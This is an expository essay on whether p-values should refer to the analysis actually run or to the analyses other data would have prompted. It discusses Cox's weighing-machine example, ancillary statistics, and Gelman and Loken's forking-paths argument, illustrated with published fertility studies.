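# Should a p-value refer to the test actually run, or to the tests other data would have prompted?

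## P-values, error rates and analyses that depend on the data

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a stated hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, were true. Researchers in psychology, medicine and many other fields conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. The probability refers to imaginary repetitions of the study, and statisticians disagree about how to define those repetitions when the researcher chose the analysis only after seeing the data.

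Rubin (2017) gives a simple case in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*. A researcher predicts that men have higher self-esteem than women and collects questionnaire scores from both. The scores turn out to be skewed, with most bunched toward one end of the scale and a long tail at the other. A t test, the standard way of comparing two averages, works best when scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the researcher takes logarithms of the scores to reduce the skew and then runs one t test. Suppose it gives p = 0.03.

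The researcher ran only one test and had a respectable reason for choosing it. But the scores in a new sample might not be skewed, and the researcher would then run the t test on the raw scores. "If the study were repeated" could therefore mean drawing many samples and running the t test on logged scores every time, since that test produced the 0.03. It could also mean drawing many samples and applying the researcher's rule to each, taking logs only when the scores are skewed.

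Rubin's 2017 article adopts the rule, saying that a researcher who transforms skewed scores once has made "an implicit commitment" to apply the same rule to later samples. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, prefers the other answer. In that paper's example, a researcher adds a control variable because it happens to correlate with the outcome, and the imaginary long run includes that variable every time, whatever the later samples look like. Both answers are coherent, but they can give different error rates for the same reported result.

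### The basic definitions

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the statistician David Cox set out the standard machinery in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (Mayo and Cox, 2006). It starts from a *null hypothesis*, written H₀, which is a claim about the probability distribution behind the data. In the self-esteem study, H₀ could be that men's and women's scores follow the same distribution. (Strictly, a t test on logged scores compares average logs and a t test on raw scores compares average scores. If the two distributions are identical, neither average differs.)

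Next comes a test statistic T, a number computed from the data. It has to satisfy two conditions: larger values mean worse agreement with H₀, and its distribution when H₀ is true is known. For the t test it is the gap between the two averages, divided by an estimate of how much that gap would vary by chance. If the observed value is t, the p-value is

p = P(T ≥ t; H₀),

where the semicolon means "calculated on the supposition that". The supposition matters. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3 percent chance that men and women have equal self-esteem. As Rubin points out in the 2024 article, that would be the probability of the null hypothesis given the result, and a significance test supplies only a probability of results given the null hypothesis.

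Some researchers use the p-value only as a graded measure of how well the data fit H₀. Others set a cutoff in advance, called the *significance level* (written α and usually 0.05), and reject H₀ whenever p is at or below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *Type I error*, and the *Type I error rate* is how often that would happen over a long run of samples if H₀ were true. Mayo and Cox connect the two practices by interpreting p = 0.03 as the error rate a researcher would have if they treated data exactly this extreme as just enough to reject H₀. A mistake about the imaginary repetitions therefore makes both the p-value and the error rate wrong.

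Critics who say that a practice "inflates" the Type I error rate mean that the actual rate is higher than the α the researcher announced. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, cites the requirement they have in mind, from Mayo and Spanos, that if the null hypotheses are all true, the probability of observing p ≤ α should be no more than α. But a probability is defined over a set of possible outcomes, and the formula does not specify that set.

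That collection is the *reference set*. Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, calls it the "sample space" and says it usually consists of all possible samples with the same size and structure as the real one. Cox also warns, crediting R. A. Fisher and George Barnard, that thinking about repetition does not always settle which samples to include. If someone repeated the experiment, the sample size might change, and the statistician would still have to decide whether to include that variation in the calculation. In the self-esteem study, the analysis might change, and the statistician has to decide whether to include that variation too.

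One more definition covers several tests at once. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests when all their null hypotheses are true. At the 0.05 level each test has a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false rejection. If there are k independent tests, the chance that all of them avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the familywise rate is

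1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

For two tests this comes to 9.8 percent, for three to 14.3 percent, and for twenty to about 64 percent.

In 2017, Rubin applied this formula to forking analyses. Three yes-or-no choices (whether to drop questionnaire items, whether to transform the scores, whether to include a control variable) make eight possible analyses, for which the formula gives an error rate of 33.66 percent. That figure is best treated as an upper bound. The formula describes someone who runs all eight tests and rejects if any one of them is significant, whereas the researcher in the example runs only one. The chosen test can reject only if at least one test in the set would, so the researcher's error rate can't exceed the familywise rate but may be lower. The familywise rate itself is lower when the tests tend to agree, as t tests on raw and logged versions of the same scores generally do.

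Counting possible tests also misleads when one of them would rarely be run. If the skewness of the scores determines the choice of test, large samples will nearly always lead to the same one, because their skewness nearly always matches the population's. Rubin notes this and argues that the other test still counts, even if it would be run only once in the long run. Even if it does, a test run in one of every ten thousand samples can change the error rate by at most one in ten thousand.

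### Forking paths and p-hacking

The self-esteem researcher faced what the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call a *forking path*, a point where the data determine which analysis to run, even if the researcher runs only one. Other common examples are excluding participants who score more than three standard deviations from the average, or switching to a different test because the two groups turn out to have unequal variances.

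*P-hacking* is running several analyses and reporting those that give a desired result, without disclosing or correcting for the rest. An example from Rubin in 2026 could concern the same question about gender and self-esteem as the first example. A researcher runs a t test on the full sample and gets p = 0.061, then removes an outlier, gets p = 0.032, and publishes only the second result. Readers would see much the same report in both cases, with some adjustment to the data and one t test giving p = 0.03. But the p-hacker left out a failed test, and ran the second because the first failed. The researcher who took logs had no unreported test, and chose that adjustment by looking at the shape of the scores rather than the gap between men and women.

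Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, put the distinction into notation. Let y be the data and φ the analysis choices, such as exclusions, transformations and control variables. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who runs a single test but lets the data determine φ computes T(y; φ(y)). One who tries many versions and reports the best computes T(y; φ_best(y)), which Gelman and Loken call "fishing". They attribute much of the bad temper in this debate to confusion between these procedures. When they say that researchers commonly compute T(y; φ(y)), the researchers hear an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one analysis, as if this showed that they had fixed φ in advance.

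Usage of "forking path" also varies. Rubin (2017) treats p-hacking as a "result-biased" kind of forking path and calls rules like the skewness rule "result-neutral". A result-neutral rule has a known number of branches, but nobody can say how many tests a p-hacker would have tried in another sample before one worked. Keeping "p-hacking" and "forking path" as separate terms is clearer, because p-hacking involves tests that somebody ran and hid, while a forking path may involve only tests that nobody ran.

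### Three error rates for one test

When the choice of test depends on the data, "the Type I error rate of this test" can refer to three quantities. All three assume that the null hypothesis is true, but they differ in which samples they count and how those samples are analyzed.

| Rate | Samples that count | What the researcher does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-test error rate | Every sample, skewed or not | Always runs the t test on logged scores |
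| Selection-conditional error rate | Only samples skewed enough to trigger the transformation | Runs the t test on logged scores |
| Overall error rate | Every sample, skewed or not | Takes logs if the scores are skewed, uses raw scores if not |

The fixed-test rate, also called the nominal rate, is the one that the usual formulas and software give. It is 5 percent by design if the assumptions of the t test hold. The overall rate describes the whole procedure, including the choice of test. It is an average of the selection-conditional rates for the different tests, weighted by how often the data lead to each.

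If the feature of the data that determines the choice of test is unrelated to whether that test will reject, all three rates are the same and the argument makes no practical difference. The rates can differ when the feature and the test result are related. In the extreme case, the researcher looks at the results and chooses the test with the smallest p-value.

### What "conditional" means

The words "conditional" and "unconditional" are common in this literature and will probably mislead readers, because authors use them in at least three ways.

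Cox's paper describes an experiment in which a random device picks which of two instruments, of very different precision, takes the measurement. The *conditional* test considers only the instrument picked and ignores what the other would have done, while the *unconditional* test takes both into account.

Selective inference is the branch of statistics that corrects for using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Statisticians who work on it condition on the selection event, meaning they consider only the possible samples that would have led to the same choice. This also takes the choice as given, but does so in order to correct for it.

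Rubin (2024) follows that second usage, which reverses Cox's vocabulary. Rubin calls an inference "unconditional" if it is limited to the selected data and makes no allowance for the selection. Rubin cites Cox's paper in support of limiting inferences in this way, so the position called "unconditional" draws on Cox's conditional test.

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, uses "conditional" in a different sense. Greenland and Rafi (2019), in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, call an interpretation conditional if it takes the background assumptions of the analysis for granted, and unconditional if it does not. They say explicitly that this is the ordinary logical sense of the word, not the technical one. On their unconditional interpretation, p = 0.03 in the self-esteem study counts against several claims taken together: that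 men and women do not differ, that the t test's assumptions hold, and that nobody picked this result for its p-value. At least one of these claims may well be false, but the p-value does not indicate which. Their advice to emphasize unconditional interpretations is compatible with either side of the dispute about repetitions.

The terms used from here on follow Cox. The *conditional reading* is the view that the reference set should treat the analysis actually performed as given. The *unconditional reading* is the view that it should also include the analyses the researcher would have performed on other data. The unconditional reading leads to the overall error rate. The conditional reading leads to the fixed-test rate, unless the calculation also discards the samples in which the researcher would have chosen a different analysis. It then gives the selection-conditional rate, which is always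 called by that name here. The fixed-test and selection-conditional rates are the same in Cox's example because the outcome of his random device has no bearing on the quantity under study. They may differ when the choice of test depends on the sample's skewness, which might be related to the result of a t test.

This also helps explain why Cox and Mayo are cited on both sides. In *Cox's (1958) Chestnut*, Mayo (2020) endorses Cox's view of the two instruments and quotes a 2010 paper in which she and Cox also argue that, once the instrument is known, the p-value should refer to "the experiment actually run". Rubin cites the 2010 paper in support of the conditional reading. But Mayo and Cox also consider an investigator who runs twenty tests and reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05. They want that p-value adjusted, because the chance of finding at least one such result is about 0.64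 even if there are no real effects. Rubin's 2026 article therefore lists them among the opponents of that reading.

Mayo and Cox see no conflict. In each case they ask whether the procedure would often have produced apparent evidence against a true null hypothesis, in a way that matters for interpreting these particular data. Hunting through twenty tests creates that danger, but tossing a coin to choose an instrument does not. Taking logs of skewed scores is not obviously like either. Mayo and Cox discuss a similar example, a regression in which the investigator switches to logarithms after inspecting the data, and they list it separately from the hunt through twenty tests. They warn against treating such cases as the same merely because the data influenced the analysis in all of them.

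## Cox's argument for conditioning on the measurement actually made

The best-known argument for the conditional reading is a thought experiment in Cox's 1958 paper, often called the weighing machine example. Mayo gives a short version in *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example*. Someone weighs themselves half the time on a scale that is always right and half the time on one that is right with probability 0.5. Over many weighings, three quarters of the readings will be right. But if they know that today's reading came from the worse scale, that figure has little to do with how much they should trust it.

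Cox's own version is harder to dismiss as a trick, because averaging over the two instruments produces a more powerful test.

### The two tests

Suppose an object should weigh 100 grams, and let θ be its unknown excess weight in grams. The null hypothesis is θ = 0. A fair coin picks one of two scales and the researcher takes a single reading, x, of the excess. Readings on either scale follow a bell curve centred on θ, with a standard deviation of s₁ = 10 grams on the imprecise scale and s₂ = 1 gram on the precise one. The researcher knows both figures and knows which scale the coin picked. (Cox asks only that s₁ be much larger than s₂. Values of 10 and 1 fit the cutoffs in his paper.)

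The researcher wants a 5 percent test with a good chance of detecting an excess of about s₁, or 10 grams. A test's *power* against a particular alternative is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that alternative is true.

The obvious procedure, the conditional test, is to run an ordinary 5 percent test on whichever scale came up, rejecting if x is more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero. Cox points out that another test, with cutoffs of about 1.28s₁ and 5s₂, has greater power over the experiment as a whole.

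| | Conditional test | Most powerful test |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the imprecise scale | 16.4 g | 12.8 g |
| Cutoff on the precise scale | 1.64 g | 5 g |
| Type I error rate, imprecise scale | 5% | 10% |
| Type I error rate, precise scale | 5% | about 0.00003% |
| Type I error rate, average | 5% | 5% |
| Power at θ = 10 g, imprecise scale | 26% | 39% |
| Power at θ = 10 g, precise scale | almost 100% | almost 100% |
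| Power at θ = 10 g, average | 63% | about 70% |

The second test comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about how to get the most power for a given Type I error rate. The test rejects the null hypothesis whenever the reading is at least c times as probable under the alternative as under the null, with the same c for both scales. On the precise scale, readings centred on 0 and readings centred on 10 hardly overlap, so a cutoff of 5 makes almost no errors of either kind. The researcher can therefore let the Type I error rate on the imprecise scale rise to 10 percent, which detects more real effects. Because each scale is used half the time, the overall rate is still 5 percent.

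The two tests also give different p-values for the same reading. Suppose the coin picks the imprecise scale, which reads 14 grams. For that scale alone, the chance of a reading at least this high when θ = 0 is 0.08. Over the whole experiment, if we rank outcomes as the most powerful test does, p is 0.04. It halves because half of the imagined repetitions use the precise scale, which would almost never produce such strong evidence against a true null hypothesis. Cox objects to counting those repetitions, because the researcher knows that the reading came from the imprecise scale, and the fact that the coin might have landed the other way "seems irrelevant" to interpreting it.

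The opposite happens with a reading of 3 grams on the precise scale. The reading is three standard deviations above zero, so its conditional p-value is about 0.001, but under the most powerful test's ranking p is about 0.50. This is because 3 is far closer to 0 than to 10, so if those were the only two possibilities, the reading would favour zero. But if the excess might really be 3 grams, the most powerful test against 10 grams is a poor one. Its average power at θ = 3 is about 9 percent, against 50 percent for the conditional test. The gain that Cox describes holds near the alternative the test was designed for.

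### Learning from data and following a rule

Cox writes that the most powerful test is "in order" if the aim is to make statements by a rule with specified long-run properties, although he doubts that it is sensible to ask for these particular properties. He thinks the test is "surely no good" if the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have".

Cox bases this argument on a distinction between inferences and decisions, which he discusses in the first part of his paper. He defines an inference as a statement about a population with a measure of its uncertainty. A decision also depends on the losses from being wrong and on what people knew beforehand. In one of his examples, an experiment compares two industrial processes. The inference might be that process A has the higher yield, with a difference significant at the 1 in 1,000 level and a range of plausible sizes. The decision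 might be to switch to process A, which depends on whether a difference of that size would matter in practice. Cox classes a p-value as an inference when it is used to measure how well data agree with a hypothesis, and a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting hypotheses as a decision procedure.

Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, describe a setting where people clearly want the decision procedure. A factory periodically checks whether a production line has drifted out of alignment, using whichever of two gauges happens to be free. Stopping the line is expensive, so the company fixes the overall rate of false alarms at 5 percent. The checks recur, and the company pays for the average result. With gauges like the two scales above, 1,000 checks of a faulty line would catch about 695 faults using the most powerful test and 630 using the conditional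 one, for the same rate of false alarms, so a manager who insisted on conditioning would waste money.

This is an objection to conditioning in every case, which Cox did not propose. It still leaves open who resembles the factory manager. A scientist interpreting one experiment does not, but a journal editor who wants to limit the share of false findings across thousands of papers might.

The amount of power lost by conditioning also varies a great deal. If one scale were only twice as precise as the other, the best unconditional test would raise the average power at θ = s₁ from 44.9 to 45.0 percent. Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity*, add that the loss of efficiency from conditioning typically disappears as samples grow. Comparing power also presupposes a reference set. Erich Lehmann, a leading exponent of Neyman-Pearson theory, held in 1993 that when power and conditioning conflict, the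 choice of reference set takes priority because it "determines the meaning of the probability statements" (quoted in a comment under Mayo's post).

Conditioning also preserves long-run guarantees. The conditional test has a 5 percent error rate on each scale, and therefore overall. *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* (Berger, 2023) makes the point with an estimation example. A researcher takes two observations, each of which is θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability, where θ is unknown. If the observations differ, their midpoint must be θ. If they agree, the researcher guesses that θ is one less than the shared value, and is right half the time.

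The procedure is right 75 percent of the time. The researcher could therefore always report 75 percent confidence, or report 100 percent when the observations differ and 50 percent when they agree. Both policies average 75 percent. Berger penalizes each report by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average penalty is 3/16 for the constant report and 2/16 for the conditional one, so the conditional report is closer to the truth on average by this measure.

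### What to hold fixed

Cox draws a general rule from the example. As far as possible, the reference set should consist of outcomes similar to the observed one in every respect that does not help to distinguish between possible values of θ. The choice of scale does not help, because the coin lands on each side half the time whether or not the object weighs too much. But the choice does indicate how precise the reading is. The researcher should therefore compare the reading only with other readings from the same scale.

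A feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the quantity being studied is an *ancillary statistic*. If A is ancillary and the researcher observes A = a, the conditional p-value is

p = P(T ≥ t | A = a; H₀),

where the vertical bar means "among outcomes with". Cox's formal definition has one more requirement. The researcher first reduces the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, which is the shortest summary that keeps all the information about θ, and then looks for an ancillary part within that summary. In the example the summary consists of the reading and the name of the scale, and the name of the scale is the ancillary part.

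The idea came from Fisher (1935), who wrote in *The Logic of Inductive Inference* that ancillary statistics "tell us nothing about the value of the parameter" but do indicate how good an estimate of it we have. He compared them to the size of a sample. A poll of 2,000 people deserves more trust than a poll of 200, and if the pollster had tossed a coin to decide between them, hardly anyone would average the two margins of error.

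Fisher applied the idea to a study of criminals' twins. Of 13 identical twins of convicted criminals, 10 had convictions themselves. Of 17 same-sex fraternal twins, 2 did. Fisher proposed erasing these counts and keeping only the totals: 13 identical and 17 fraternal twins, 12 with convictions and 18 without. If the totals alone give no information about whether the kind of twin matters, the only outcomes to consider are the 13 possible sets of counts with those totals. Among those, the probability of finding two or fewer convicted fraternal twins, if conviction were equally likely for both kinds, is about 1 in 2,150. Fisher deliberately left out the variation in the total number of convictions, although a real repetition of the study would almost certainly have found a different number.

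In *Ancillary Statistics*, Ghosh, Reid and Fraser (2010) trace two related arguments for conditioning to Fisher. One is that a calculation should use only the possible outcomes relevant to the case at hand. The other is that conditioning recovers information that an estimate alone would lose. Cox drew on Barnard's 1947 paper on the meaning of significance levels.

Researchers often follow this advice without noticing. Suppose someone measures income and health in a random sample and estimates how health changes with income. Another sample would contain different incomes, and a wider spread of incomes would give a more precise estimate. But the usual regression formulas treat the observed incomes as fixed. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, call this the most important example of conditioning. They argue more generally, much as Cox did in 1958, that if statisticians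 judge a method by its performance in hypothetical repetitions, the repetitions should match "the very particular set of data under analysis".

### When two features qualify

Wilkinson (1977), in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, thought Cox's example showed that maximizing power was in some respects an unsound principle for inference, and knew of no good counterexample to conditioning. But conditioning has proved hard to state as a general principle. Cox (1978), in *Foundations of Statistical Inference*, admitted that nobody seemed to have found a satisfactory mathematical formulation, and in 2015 Reid and Cox still called conditionality the "most elusive to formulate" of the classical principles.

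The main trouble is that an experiment can have more than one ancillary statistic, as the statistician Debabrata Basu showed in 1959. *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (Evans and Frangakis, 2022) gives a small example with two hypotheses, A and B, and four possible outcomes, which are easiest to picture as a two-by-two grid.

| Outcome | Probability under A | Probability under B |
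|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| Top right | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Bottom left | 4/12 | 5/12 |
| Bottom right | 4/12 | 3/12 |

The top row has probability 4/12 under both hypotheses, and the left column has probability 6/12 under both, so the row and the column are each ancillary. If the outcome is top left, which is the strongest possible evidence against B, the p-value for B is 1/4 conditional on the row, 1/6 conditional on the column, and 1/12 with no conditioning.

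Conditioning on both features does not solve the problem, because the row and the column together identify the outcome completely, and the probability of the outcome depends on which hypothesis is true. Cox's formal definition does not solve it either. The ratio of an outcome's probability under A to its probability under B is different for each of the four outcomes (2, 2/3, 4/5 and 4/3, in the order of the table), so the minimal sufficient statistic is the outcome itself, which includes both features.

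Lehmann and Scholz describe a way to choose between ancillary statistics that Cox proposed in 1971. Conditioning is meant to separate informative data from uninformative data, as with the good and bad scales, so a researcher should use the ancillary statistic whose values correspond to the most widely varying amounts of information. Cox's measure of information requires a continuously varying parameter, but the same idea works roughly here. The probabilities that the two hypotheses give for the outcome falling on the left differ by 25 percentage points in the top row and 12.5 points in the bottom row. Their probabilities for the outcome falling in the top row differ by about 17 points in each column. By this measure, only the rows differ in how informative they are, which suggests conditioning on the row and reporting 1/4.

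Peña and Berger reply that Cox's criterion works for one of Basu's examples but gives no definite answer in some others. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) rejects a purely mathematical criterion and leaves the choice to context. Its example is a survey that counts men and women with and without cellphones. The number of men and the number of phone owners are each ancillary, and conditioning on one rather than the other changes the precision of the estimate but not the estimate itself.

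Evans and Frangakis propose a more drastic remedy. They argue that a feature counts as uninformative only if it would stay uninformative when the distribution of any other ancillary statistic changed. The column in the grid fails this check, because if the top row came up half the time instead of a third, with everything within the rows unchanged, the left column would have probability 0.5 under A and about 0.44 under B. The row fails a similar check. Only features that pass are eligible, and among those there is always a single best one to condition on. However, this often amounts to not conditioning, and in the grid it leads back to 1/12. The coin in Cox's example does pass, because that experiment contains no other ancillary statistic.

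So the ambiguity does not affect the case that made conditioning persuasive. But it does mean that the rule "condition on whatever is uninformative" is not enough by itself to choose a reference set, and a researcher who relies on it has to explain why they condition on one feature and not another.

### How far conditioning should go

Cox was prepared to condition even when this left a test only two possible p-values. One of his examples, adapted from a referee's, has a single observation x between −1/2 and 1/2, with probability density 1 + 2θx. If θ is zero, all values are equally likely. If θ is positive, positive values are more likely than negative ones. The distance of x from zero has the same distribution whatever θ is, so it is ancillary, and Cox's rule is to hold it fixed. Only the sign of x can then vary, so a test of θ = 0 against positive θ gives a p-value of 1/2 if x is positive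 and 1 if it is negative.

An observation of 0.49 would have an unconditional p-value of 0.01, since only one value in a hundred would be that high under the null hypothesis. Its conditional p-value is 0.5, which Cox calls curious but reasonable. This result has some merit, because no permitted value of θ makes an observation of 0.49 even twice as probable as the null hypothesis does. But an observation of 0.01 also has a conditional p-value of 0.5, although it is practically useless as evidence. Conditioning therefore avoids a misleadingly small p-value but fails to distinguish weak evidence from almost none.

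Randomized experiments pose a more practical difficulty for conditioning. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 10 of 20 patients to a drug. The assignment has known probabilities that do not depend on whether the drug works, so it is ancillary, like the choice of scale. But one standard way to test the drug is to calculate how often other random assignments would have produced as large a difference between the groups. A researcher who conditions on the actual assignment has no other assignments to compare it with. Lehmann and Scholz conclude that conditioning here would largely defeat the purpose of randomizing.

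Cox said in 1978 that conditioning has a place in careful discussions of randomization too. Researchers sometimes reject a random assignment because it looks unsatisfactory, for example when most of the older patients have ended up in one group. They then stop treating all possible assignments as equally relevant. How much of the assignment to hold fixed is a matter of judgment, and the definition of an ancillary statistic does not settle it.

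The definition can also be too strict. Peña and Berger modify the example with two observations, each above or below θ, by letting the chance of landing above depend very slightly on θ, with a coefficient of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Whether the observations agree is then no longer exactly ancillary, so a literal reading of the rule forbids conditioning on it, even though the change makes no practical difference. Reid and Cox mention approximate versions of ancillarity that could cover such cases, though they describe the details as relatively complex. Allan Birnbaum raised the opposite concern in 1962, arguing that conditioning combined with sufficiency leads to a principle that rules out p-values altogether. Statisticians still dispute his argument.

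The most secure part of Cox's argument, usually called the *weak conditionality principle*, is also the narrowest. Under this principle, if a random device unrelated to the hypothesis chose which experiment to run, and we know the choice, inference should use that experiment alone. In Cox's example, the coin lands before anyone takes a reading and has no influence on whether the chosen scale will read high or low. The self-esteem researcher instead took logarithms because of skewness in the same scores that went into the t test, and the principle does not determine whether to hold that skewness fixed.

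## Gelman and Loken's case for counting the analyses other data would have prompted

Gelman and Loken would not hold the skewness fixed. If a less skewed sample would have led the researcher to run the t test on raw scores, they think that test belongs in the calculation, although nobody ran it. They made this case in their 2013 manuscript and again in a shorter magazine version, *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014). (The magazine's editors added an incorrect definition of the p-value, which Gelman, in *I didn't say that! Part 2*, corrected.)

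### The argument

A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence because such a result would be unusual if the null hypothesis were true. How unusual depends on how many of the other data sets the researcher might have collected would also have given a significant result. To work that out, we need to know which test the researcher would have run on each one. If it would always have been the same test, the standard formula is correct. But if some data sets would have led to a different test, the standard formula leaves out the significant results that test would have given. Gelman and Loken conclude that a researcher can have a multiple-comparisons problem after making only one comparison.

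Gelman and Loken's main example is an imaginary study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test when the questions concern either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that the context affects the two parties differently. The researcher might find this effect only among men and attribute it to men being more ideological, or only among women and attribute it to women being more sensitive to context. Or the effect might not be significant in either sex, but the difference between the sexes might be. The researcher also has to divide a seven-point scale into Democrats and Republicans and decide what to do with independents. The scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and after seeing the data, the researcher may think that only one of them is the natural one to test.

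Their notation, with y for the data and φ for the analysis choices, separates four procedures.

| Procedure | Notation | In the mathematics study |
|---|---|---|
| A single standard test | T(y) | There is only one way to compare the parties |
| A test chosen in advance from several | T(y; φ) | The researcher decides beforehand to test men only |
| One test, chosen in light of the data | T(y; φ(y)) | The researcher notices a pattern among men and tests men |
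| Many tests, with the best one reported | T(y; φ_best(y)) | The researcher tests every group and reports the smallest p-value |

For one test chosen in light of the data, the overall error rate is

Σ P(the data lead to test j, and test j rejects; H₀),

with one term for every test that some possible data set would have prompted.

Suppose the study has equal numbers of men and women, and context has no effect on anyone. The researcher plots the results and runs one test, at the 5 percent level, on the sex that shows the larger effect. That test will be significant whenever a test on either sex would have been, so the overall error rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Running both tests and reporting the better one would give the same rate. In the 2014 article, Gelman and Loken say that choosing a test in light of the data has the same effect as deliberate fishing, and in this case they are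 right.

But that is because the plot reveals which test will give the lower p-value. If the researcher tested whichever sex had more participants, other data could still have prompted a different test, yet the error rate would stay at 5 percent. Gelman and Loken say that treating a p-value as evidence requires "a strong claim that the same analysis would have been performed" on different data. Their argument doesn't need a condition that strict, because the error rate rises only if the choice tends to favour significant results.

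In 2014, a reader of Gelman's blog suggested that it would be hard to favour significant results without running several tests. Gelman replied by describing a researcher who expects two variables to go together and notices a participant who is high on one and low on the other. The participant also gave a joke answer to another question, so the researcher drops them from the data. That decision is reasonable, but the researcher might never have noticed the joke answer if the participant's scores had fit the theory.

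### Two studies of fertility

Gelman and Loken discuss four published psychology papers. Two of them are useful to compare because they tested similar theories with similar methods and appeared in the same journal in the same year.

Before the 2012 US presidential election, Kristina Durante and colleagues surveyed women about politics, religion and their menstrual cycles. They reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and women in relationships more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. Among women in relationships, 40 percent of those near ovulation supported Romney, compared with 23 percent of those at less fertile times.

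Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy asked 100 women online and 24 college students what colour shirt they were wearing. They reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely than other women to wear red or pink.

| Fork | Durante and colleagues | Beall and Tracy | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile days of the cycle | Days 7–14 | Days 6–14 | Days 10–17 or 12–17, according to two health websites |
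| Days to compare them with | Days 17–25 | All other days | Either study could have used the other's choice |
| Outcome | Voting, political attitudes and religiosity | Red and pink combined | One political question; red alone or pink alone |
| Groups | Single women contrasted with women in relationships | All women together | A contrast by age or parenthood; an effect in one sample only |
| Classifying or excluding women | Counted women who were dating as single | Dropped 31 percent for imprecise or unsure answers | Married women against all others; a different standard of precision |

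Gelman and Loken argue that even the opposite result in the voting study would have suited the theory. If ovulation had made single women more conservative and married women more liberal, Durante and colleagues could have said that it draws women away from party loyalties and toward more basic biological concerns. They wrote that their hypothesis was consistent with women in general favouring the more liberal candidate, so a similar effect in both groups would have fit too.

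Sara Steegen and colleagues later counted some of the analysis options in this literature. As Gelman recounts in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), they found five ways of assessing fertility, three ways of defining the start of a cycle and three ways of classifying relationships. With a few other choices, these gave 168 possible analyses. The analyses overlap heavily, so the count does not translate directly into an error rate, but it shows how many choices the theory left open.

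The clothing study also departed from its own rules about whom to include. It was supposed to include only women more than five days from the start of their period, but 9 of the 24 students and 22 percent of the online sample did not meet this condition. The online sample was meant to be under 40 but included women as old as 47. Gelman and Loken take these inconsistencies as a sign that nobody had settled all the details in advance, though they do not accuse Beall and Tracy of bending the rules to get a result.

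### The exchange with Beall and Tracy

Gelman first criticized the clothing study in a July 2013 article for Slate, *Too Good to Be True*. Tracy and Beall replied within a week, and Gelman posted their reply with his answer in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my critique* (2013).

Tracy and Beall said they had set out to test one hypothesis, which came from earlier research, including a paper of their own. They asked only about shirts. They combined red and pink because pink is a light red and their theory concerned reddish colours in general. They took days 6–14 from previous studies before running any analysis, and never tried another window. They agreed that some of their exclusions were judgment calls, so they had reported the results with and without them. They had also tested other colours, but said a significant result for any of those would have counted against their hypothesis.

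Gelman answered that other data would have given them other ways to succeed, not that they had run other analyses and hidden them. An effect for red alone or pink alone would have fit the theory. So would an effect for white and gray, he argued, because bland clothes might make the pink in a woman's face stand out. They could have attributed an effect in only one of the two samples to the difference in age. And if both samples had fallen just short of significance, combining them or collecting a third would have seemed reasonable.

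It is easy to believe that Tracy and Beall would have claimed success with red alone. It is harder to believe they would have done so with white or grey, and a commenter called Z objected that it was unfair to assume this about white shirts when they had clearly set out to study red. If Z is right, the tests of other colours were extra chances for the hypothesis to fail and should not raise the error rate. Tracy and Beall did say that such results would have counted against their hypothesis, but they said so after seeing the data.

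They also challenged Gelman to calculate how much flexibility it would take to make a false positive likely, which they called "a basic math problem". Two independent studies would both be significant by chance with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Gelman's answer did not include a solution.

For a rough calculation, suppose each study offered five independent routes to a significant result, and any of them would count. Each study would then succeed by chance 22.6 percent of the time, and both would succeed 5.1 percent of the time. If the same route had to work in both studies, it would take about 20 independent routes to reach 5 percent, which is a lot for choices that overlap as much as these. But if Tracy and Beall would have published an effect that appeared in only one sample, the calculation should not start from 0.0025, the chance that a single route gives a significant result in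 both studies. The chance that it does so in at least one is 9.75 percent. So the mathematics is basic only once we know what they would have accepted as success, and that was in dispute.

The argument resumed in 2014, when Tracy and Beall read the forking paths manuscript and took it to imply that they had analyzed their data in all kinds of ways and picked the analysis that worked. "No. We did not imply this," Gelman replied, pointing out that the manuscript's title also rejected that reading.

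By then there was some evidence of what Tracy and Beall did when the data came out differently. They had tried to replicate their study and found no effect, so they suspected that the effect depended on the weather. They found preliminary support for this in their earlier data, then tested it on 209 new participants and reported success. Gelman noted that they "got different data and they did different analyses". But they had published the failed replication and tested the new idea on new people, which is a sensible way to handle a surprise. They also reported that they still found the original effect when they combined all four samples (779 participants). With days 7–14 as the fertile window, the odds ratio was 1.76 (p = 0.046), compared with 3.85 and 8.67 in the two original samples.

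### Nobody knows what the researcher would have done

Gelman and Loken's calculation requires the whole function φ(y), which gives the analysis for every possible data set, but a published paper shows only the analysis for the data observed. Rubin, citing the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others, notes that without a preregistered plan nobody can list all the tests a researcher might have run, so nobody can say how far to adjust the significance level.

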